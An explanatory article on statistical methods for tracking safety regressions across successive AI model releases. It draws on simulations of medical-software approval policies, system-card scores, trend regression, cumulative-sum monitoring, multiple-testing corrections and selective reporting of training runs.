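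A developer can make twenty releases fairly quickly. Between May and August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, updated it twice and then replaced it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates involving GPT-6 Luna in October.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of medical software agree on an update procedure in advance and release new versions without a separate review of each one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated how different procedures would work.

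The simulated software classifies patients as having a condition or not, so it has a sensitivity and a specificity, like a judge that assigns safety labels. A new version is acceptable if it is no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The table gives the specificity of the approved software under six policies. Sensitivity was within half a point of specificity in every case.

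| Policy | Proposals slowly decline (final) | Proposals rise and fall (final) | Proposals improve quickly (average over time) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
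| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Any single update could look like a reasonable trade, but two in a row made the software worse on both measures. Comparing each proposal with the latest approved version led to about nine accepted updates on average and a loss of around seven points on each measure. Comparing with the first version prevented most of this loss.

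In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Comparing each proposal with the first version worked badly here. Once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original, so this policy approved about 42 updates and let the software get worse as well as better. A fixed baseline protects against slow decline below the starting point, but not against losing later improvements.

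The last two policies require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, including the first and the best. The tests run in order from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. As with requiring a pass in every category, the developer doesn't need a stricter threshold to account for making several comparisons.

The developer needs to account for testing many candidates over time. Feng and colleagues describe policies that give it a budget for false approvals. Under the first policy, each test uses part of the budget, and the developer gets that part back when the test drops out of a moving window of recent rounds. In simulations, this policy kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds below 0.2. Spread evenly across the window, that limit allows a false-approval rate of little more than 1% per candidate. The second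 policy also adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so a developer with real improvements can test more freely.

These limits slow down good updates. When every proposal was four points better on both measures, the two policies averaged 75.3% and 75.7% over the whole period, compared with 77.0% for the policy based only on the latest version. Approving every proposal did best, since all of them were improvements.

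The simulations had only 50 repetitions each and mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same. When the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, the first error-limiting policy ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% when the model was never updated. Users and attackers change their behaviour too, so a chatbot's developer can't assume a stable ranking. Feng and colleagues concede that their policies can't limit errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

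In the running example, comparing each new version with every released version would apply the 0.1-point margin to the whole series. After 20 releases, the failure rate could be about 0.1 points above the best version's, barring test errors, instead of 2 points above the first version's.

### A moving baseline at OpenAI

OpenAI's Instant models are the versions of ChatGPT that answer quickly, without long reasoning. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) lists Production Benchmark scores for four successive Instant models. An asterisk marks a change from the previous production model, GPT-5.3 Instant, that is significant by an exact McNemar test.

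| Category | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703* |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |

The score for sexual content involving minors fell at every step. Over the three steps, the failure rate on these deliberately difficult conversations rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. The last step has no asterisk, and OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 Instant comparable to its predecessor, which the card defines as not significantly different, in every category except gore and sexual content. The first two steps have no asterisks either, but the card uses asterisks only for the newest model.

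The card doesn't give the number of conversations. The rounded scores are consistent with about 116 to 119 conversations, but also with a much larger number. If the smaller figures are right, the four models failed 9, 11, 18 and 22 times, so the last model failed four more times than the one before it. That difference could not have been significant under McNemar's test even if the last model had fixed none of the previous model's failures, because four changes in one direction give p = 0.125.

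Comparing GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.1 Instant gives a different result. If both models answered the same conversations and shared no failures, which is the worst case for the test, 22 breaks and nine fixes would give p = 0.03. Any shared failures would make the p-value smaller. The paired test implies that the last two models answered the same conversations. The card doesn't state whether the two older models also answered them, although it lists all four scores in one table.

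This row stands out because it falls at all three steps, but any of the table's eight rows could have done so by chance. If nothing had changed between the models, each row would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling at every step, and there would be about a 29% chance that at least one of the eight did. The size of the decline is therefore better evidence than its regularity.

Later cards present the results differently. The July card for GPT-5.6 has no significance marks in its main table. The August card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), states in words which changes were significant but doesn't name the test. The September card for GPT-6 Astra adds 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks.

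The August card includes older models besides the immediate predecessor, so readers can see how the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.829, its May update 0.991, its June update 0.939 and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 0.922. OpenAI compared Sol with the June update and found no significant difference. By the same reasoning from rounding, the last three models failed about 1, 7 and 9 times. Sol's decline from the May update would be significant if it were the only comparison (p = 0.02 at most), but the May score is the highest in the row and is probably due in part to luck. Sol is a large improvement over the original GPT-5.5 Instant.

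In simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol scored 0.901, significantly below the June update's 0.967 but still well above the original GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.839. Publishing both comparisons lets readers see that Sol lost part of a recent gain.

### Estimating the trend over all runs

Comparing only the first and last models wastes the scores in between. A regression uses them all. For failure rates, a natural model is

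ln(failure rate after run k) = a + b × k + u_k

where *e*^*b* is the average factor by which a run multiplies the rate, and *u*_*k* is the chance deviation of one run from the trend. The deviations are a random effect, like the run effects in a mixed-effects model.

If the original model and its ten successors in the running example are each tested on 2,000 separate prompts, and the deviations are zero, the regression typically estimates a 20% cut per run, with a 95% interval from 14% to 26%. Comparing one pair of versions gave an interval from a 58% fall to a 54% rise. The regression's interval is narrower because it uses 22,000 prompts in total and assumes that one average describes all ten runs.

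Chance differences between seeds widen the interval less than might be expected, because lucky seeds in some versions and unlucky seeds in others tend to cancel. If the developer trains each version from scratch and the seed typically moves the failure rate by about 30%, the interval runs from 12% to 27%. This requires only one run of each recipe in the series.

The result is much less certain if each version continues from the previous version's weights. A chance deviation then carries over into all later versions instead of disappearing at the next run. If each step adds a deviation of about 30%, the interval for the average effect runs from a 37% cut to a 1% rise. The developer can still be confident that the tenth model is safer than the first, but can't be sure that ten more changes of the same kind would help.

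A simple trend test on the estimated counts for sexual content involving minors gives an average decline of 4.0 points per release (95% interval 1.3 to 6.7, p-value about 0.003). The p-value remains below 0.05 after multiplying by eight to correct for the eight categories in the table. This calculation depends on the estimated counts and assumes that the conversations are independent.

If seven runs make a model safer and the next three make it less safe, a straight line fitted to the scores may still show improvement. The developer should plot the individual scores around the line and compare the newest model with the best earlier one.

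### Monitoring a series as it grows

A regression looks back over a completed series. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, is designed to raise an alarm soon after something changes. Suppose the developer knows that its model fails on 1.0% of prompts and wants to notice a rise to 1.5%. On 2,000 prompts, that would be a rise from 20 failures to 30. After each release, the developer calculates

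new sum = max(0, old sum + failures − 24.7)

The reference value of 24.7 lies between 20 and 30, at the point where a count is equally likely under either rate. Counts above it raise the sum, and counts below it lower the sum towards zero. Setting the alarm at 11.4 guarantees an average of at least 100 releases between false alarms if the rate stays at 1.0% and every release gets fresh prompts.

If the failure rate rises by 0.1 points per release and each count happens to match its expected value, the chart develops like this:

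| Release | True failure rate | Failures | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1% | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 26 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 28 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 30 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 32 | 17.4 |

The alarm comes at the sixth release, long before the rate reaches 3.0%. Comparing each release with the previous one would probably have given no warning by then. With real counts, the alarm could come a few releases earlier or later.

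The chart depends on an accurate estimate of the starting rate. If the true rate was 1.2% all along, the expected count is 24, just below the reference value, and false alarms will be frequent. An estimate from an initial test of only 2,000 prompts can easily be off by that much, so the first model needs a larger test than later models.

A developer that checks the same two models after each new batch of prompts has a different problem, because repeated checks produce extra false alarms. Group-sequential tests, which Feng and colleagues use, solve this but require the number of checks to be fixed in advance. For five equally spaced checks, a common version requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each check.

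A confidence sequence allows any number of looks. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true difference. One approximate version is

D̂ ± SE × √[(1 + SE²/σ²) × (ln(1 + σ²/SE²) + 2 ln 20)]

where σ is a typical size of change that the developer chooses beforehand. The interval contains every difference against which the Bayes factor is below 20. If a particular difference is the true one, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test continues.

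With σ at 0.2 points and 35,000 prompts per model, the interval extends 3.0 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. For the one-fifth reduction in the running example, the interval has an 80% chance of excluding zero at about 68,000 prompts per model, whereas a single planned test needs 35,000 for the same chance. In return, the developer can stop testing as soon as the interval excludes zero, which happens much sooner if the improvement is large.

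### Corrections for many tests

A developer that tests eight categories at the 5% level has up to a 34% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed. Over ten releases, it runs 80 tests and should expect up to four false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest and divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false alarm, as Bonferroni does, but misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the earlier ones as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the share of false alarms among the significant results. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/*m*, and counts the *k* smallest as significant.

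In *evalci*, a software package for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's method to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models, using their published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking lost significance after the correction. These gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, with uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of these gaps.

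Small safety improvements are hard enough to detect without a correction. For the fall from 1.0% to 0.8%, Bonferroni's method has this effect:

| Number of tests | Threshold | Power, 2,000 prompts per model | Power, 35,000 prompts per model | Prompts per model for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 80% | 35,000 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.7% | 50% | 59,000 |
| 80 | 0.0006 | 0.3% | 27% | 81,000 |

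Despite that loss of power, a developer needs the correction if it wants to announce that a model has become safer on one of many categories, such as fraud. When looking for regressions, it can leave the threshold uncorrected and follow up each significant decline with a larger test of that category on new prompts. A false alarm then leads to only one extra test, whereas a correction would hide most of the real declines.

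Correcting each category separately also misses declines that are small but widespread. The GPT-5.5 Instant card covers 15 categories in its text, image and simulated-conversation tests. Two scores were significantly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant's. Of the other 13, 11 were also lower, but OpenAI describes these as comparable or not significant. If nothing had changed, at least 11 of 13 scores would have fallen only about 1% of the time. This count ignores the size of the changes, some of which were tiny, but it suggests that the declines were not all noise. A hierarchical model of all the categories could estimate the average change.

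### Changes to the test

All these methods require scores that are comparable throughout the sequence. The two OpenAI cards show how hard that is. In August, OpenAI rescored GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card | Change from GPT-5.3 Instant, May card | Change from GPT-5.3 Instant, August card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 | −7.7 points | 0 |
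| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 | −16.4 points | −20.8 points |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.836 | −5.1 points | −5.2 points |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.810 | 0.829 | −3.5 points | −4.3 points |

A reader who combined the May and August tables would see a 17-point improvement on hate that no training run had produced. The differences between the two models were more stable. In both cards, they had the same direction in every one of the eight categories except hate. Comparisons within one table are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between tables.

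A fixed baseline has to be an old model that the developer reruns each time, because an old score doesn't reflect later changes to the test. The developer therefore has to keep the old weights and the software needed to run them. When it replaces a prompt set or a judge, it should score several old models with both the old test and the new one. If the differences between models agree across the two tests, it can link the two parts of the series, although the link adds some uncertainty. If they disagree, as on hate, the developer has to start a new series.

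### Training towards the test

A test set also loses value when the developer keeps using it to make decisions. Suppose ten candidates are equally safe and the developer picks the one with the fewest failures on 2,000 shared prompts. With the overlap in the running example, the winner will score about 0.2 points better than the average candidate by luck alone, which is as large as the real improvement in the example. If the developer repeats this with every new version, the score can keep improving while the failure rate on other prompts stays the same.

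Training directly on the test prompts, or on close copies, has a stronger effect. The model may really become safer on those 2,000 prompts, so sampling more answers per prompt would only confirm the improvement. But the improvement may not extend to prompts outside the set.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each proposed version only on data collected after the proposal. A developer can do something similar by writing new prompts for each release or by keeping a sealed set for occasional use. In the running example, testing on a sealed set of 2,000 prompts after every run would be of little use, but testing on it once after the tenth run would detect the total improvement 97% of the time.

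OpenAI used another check for GPT-6 Astra, in which an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data wrote half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test. If a model does much better on the other half, its training has probably taught it to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI reports high refusal rates across these tests. The check would miss weaknesses that both attackers overlook.

### Reporting only the runs that won

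Even a perfect statistical test can't correct for runs that are missing from a series. Suppose a model has a failure rate of 1.0% and ten successive training changes have no effect on it. If each comparison uses 2,000 fresh prompts per model, about five new versions will score better than their predecessors, by an average of 0.25 percentage points. A developer that reports only those five can claim a total improvement of about 1.25 points, which is more than the original failure rate.

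Reporting only significant improvements produces fewer claims but exaggerates each one more. A trend line needs a complete record of runs, as does the prior used for shrinkage, because leaving out the versions that scored badly makes the rest look like steady progress.

A developer's record of its training runs should include every run it tested, with the date, seed, prompt set, judge and number of failures, whether or not it released the model. Publishing the counts for each release would let outsiders calculate the trend themselves. They would also no longer have to infer from three decimal places whether a drop from 0.845 to 0.810 was a difference of four conversations or 40.
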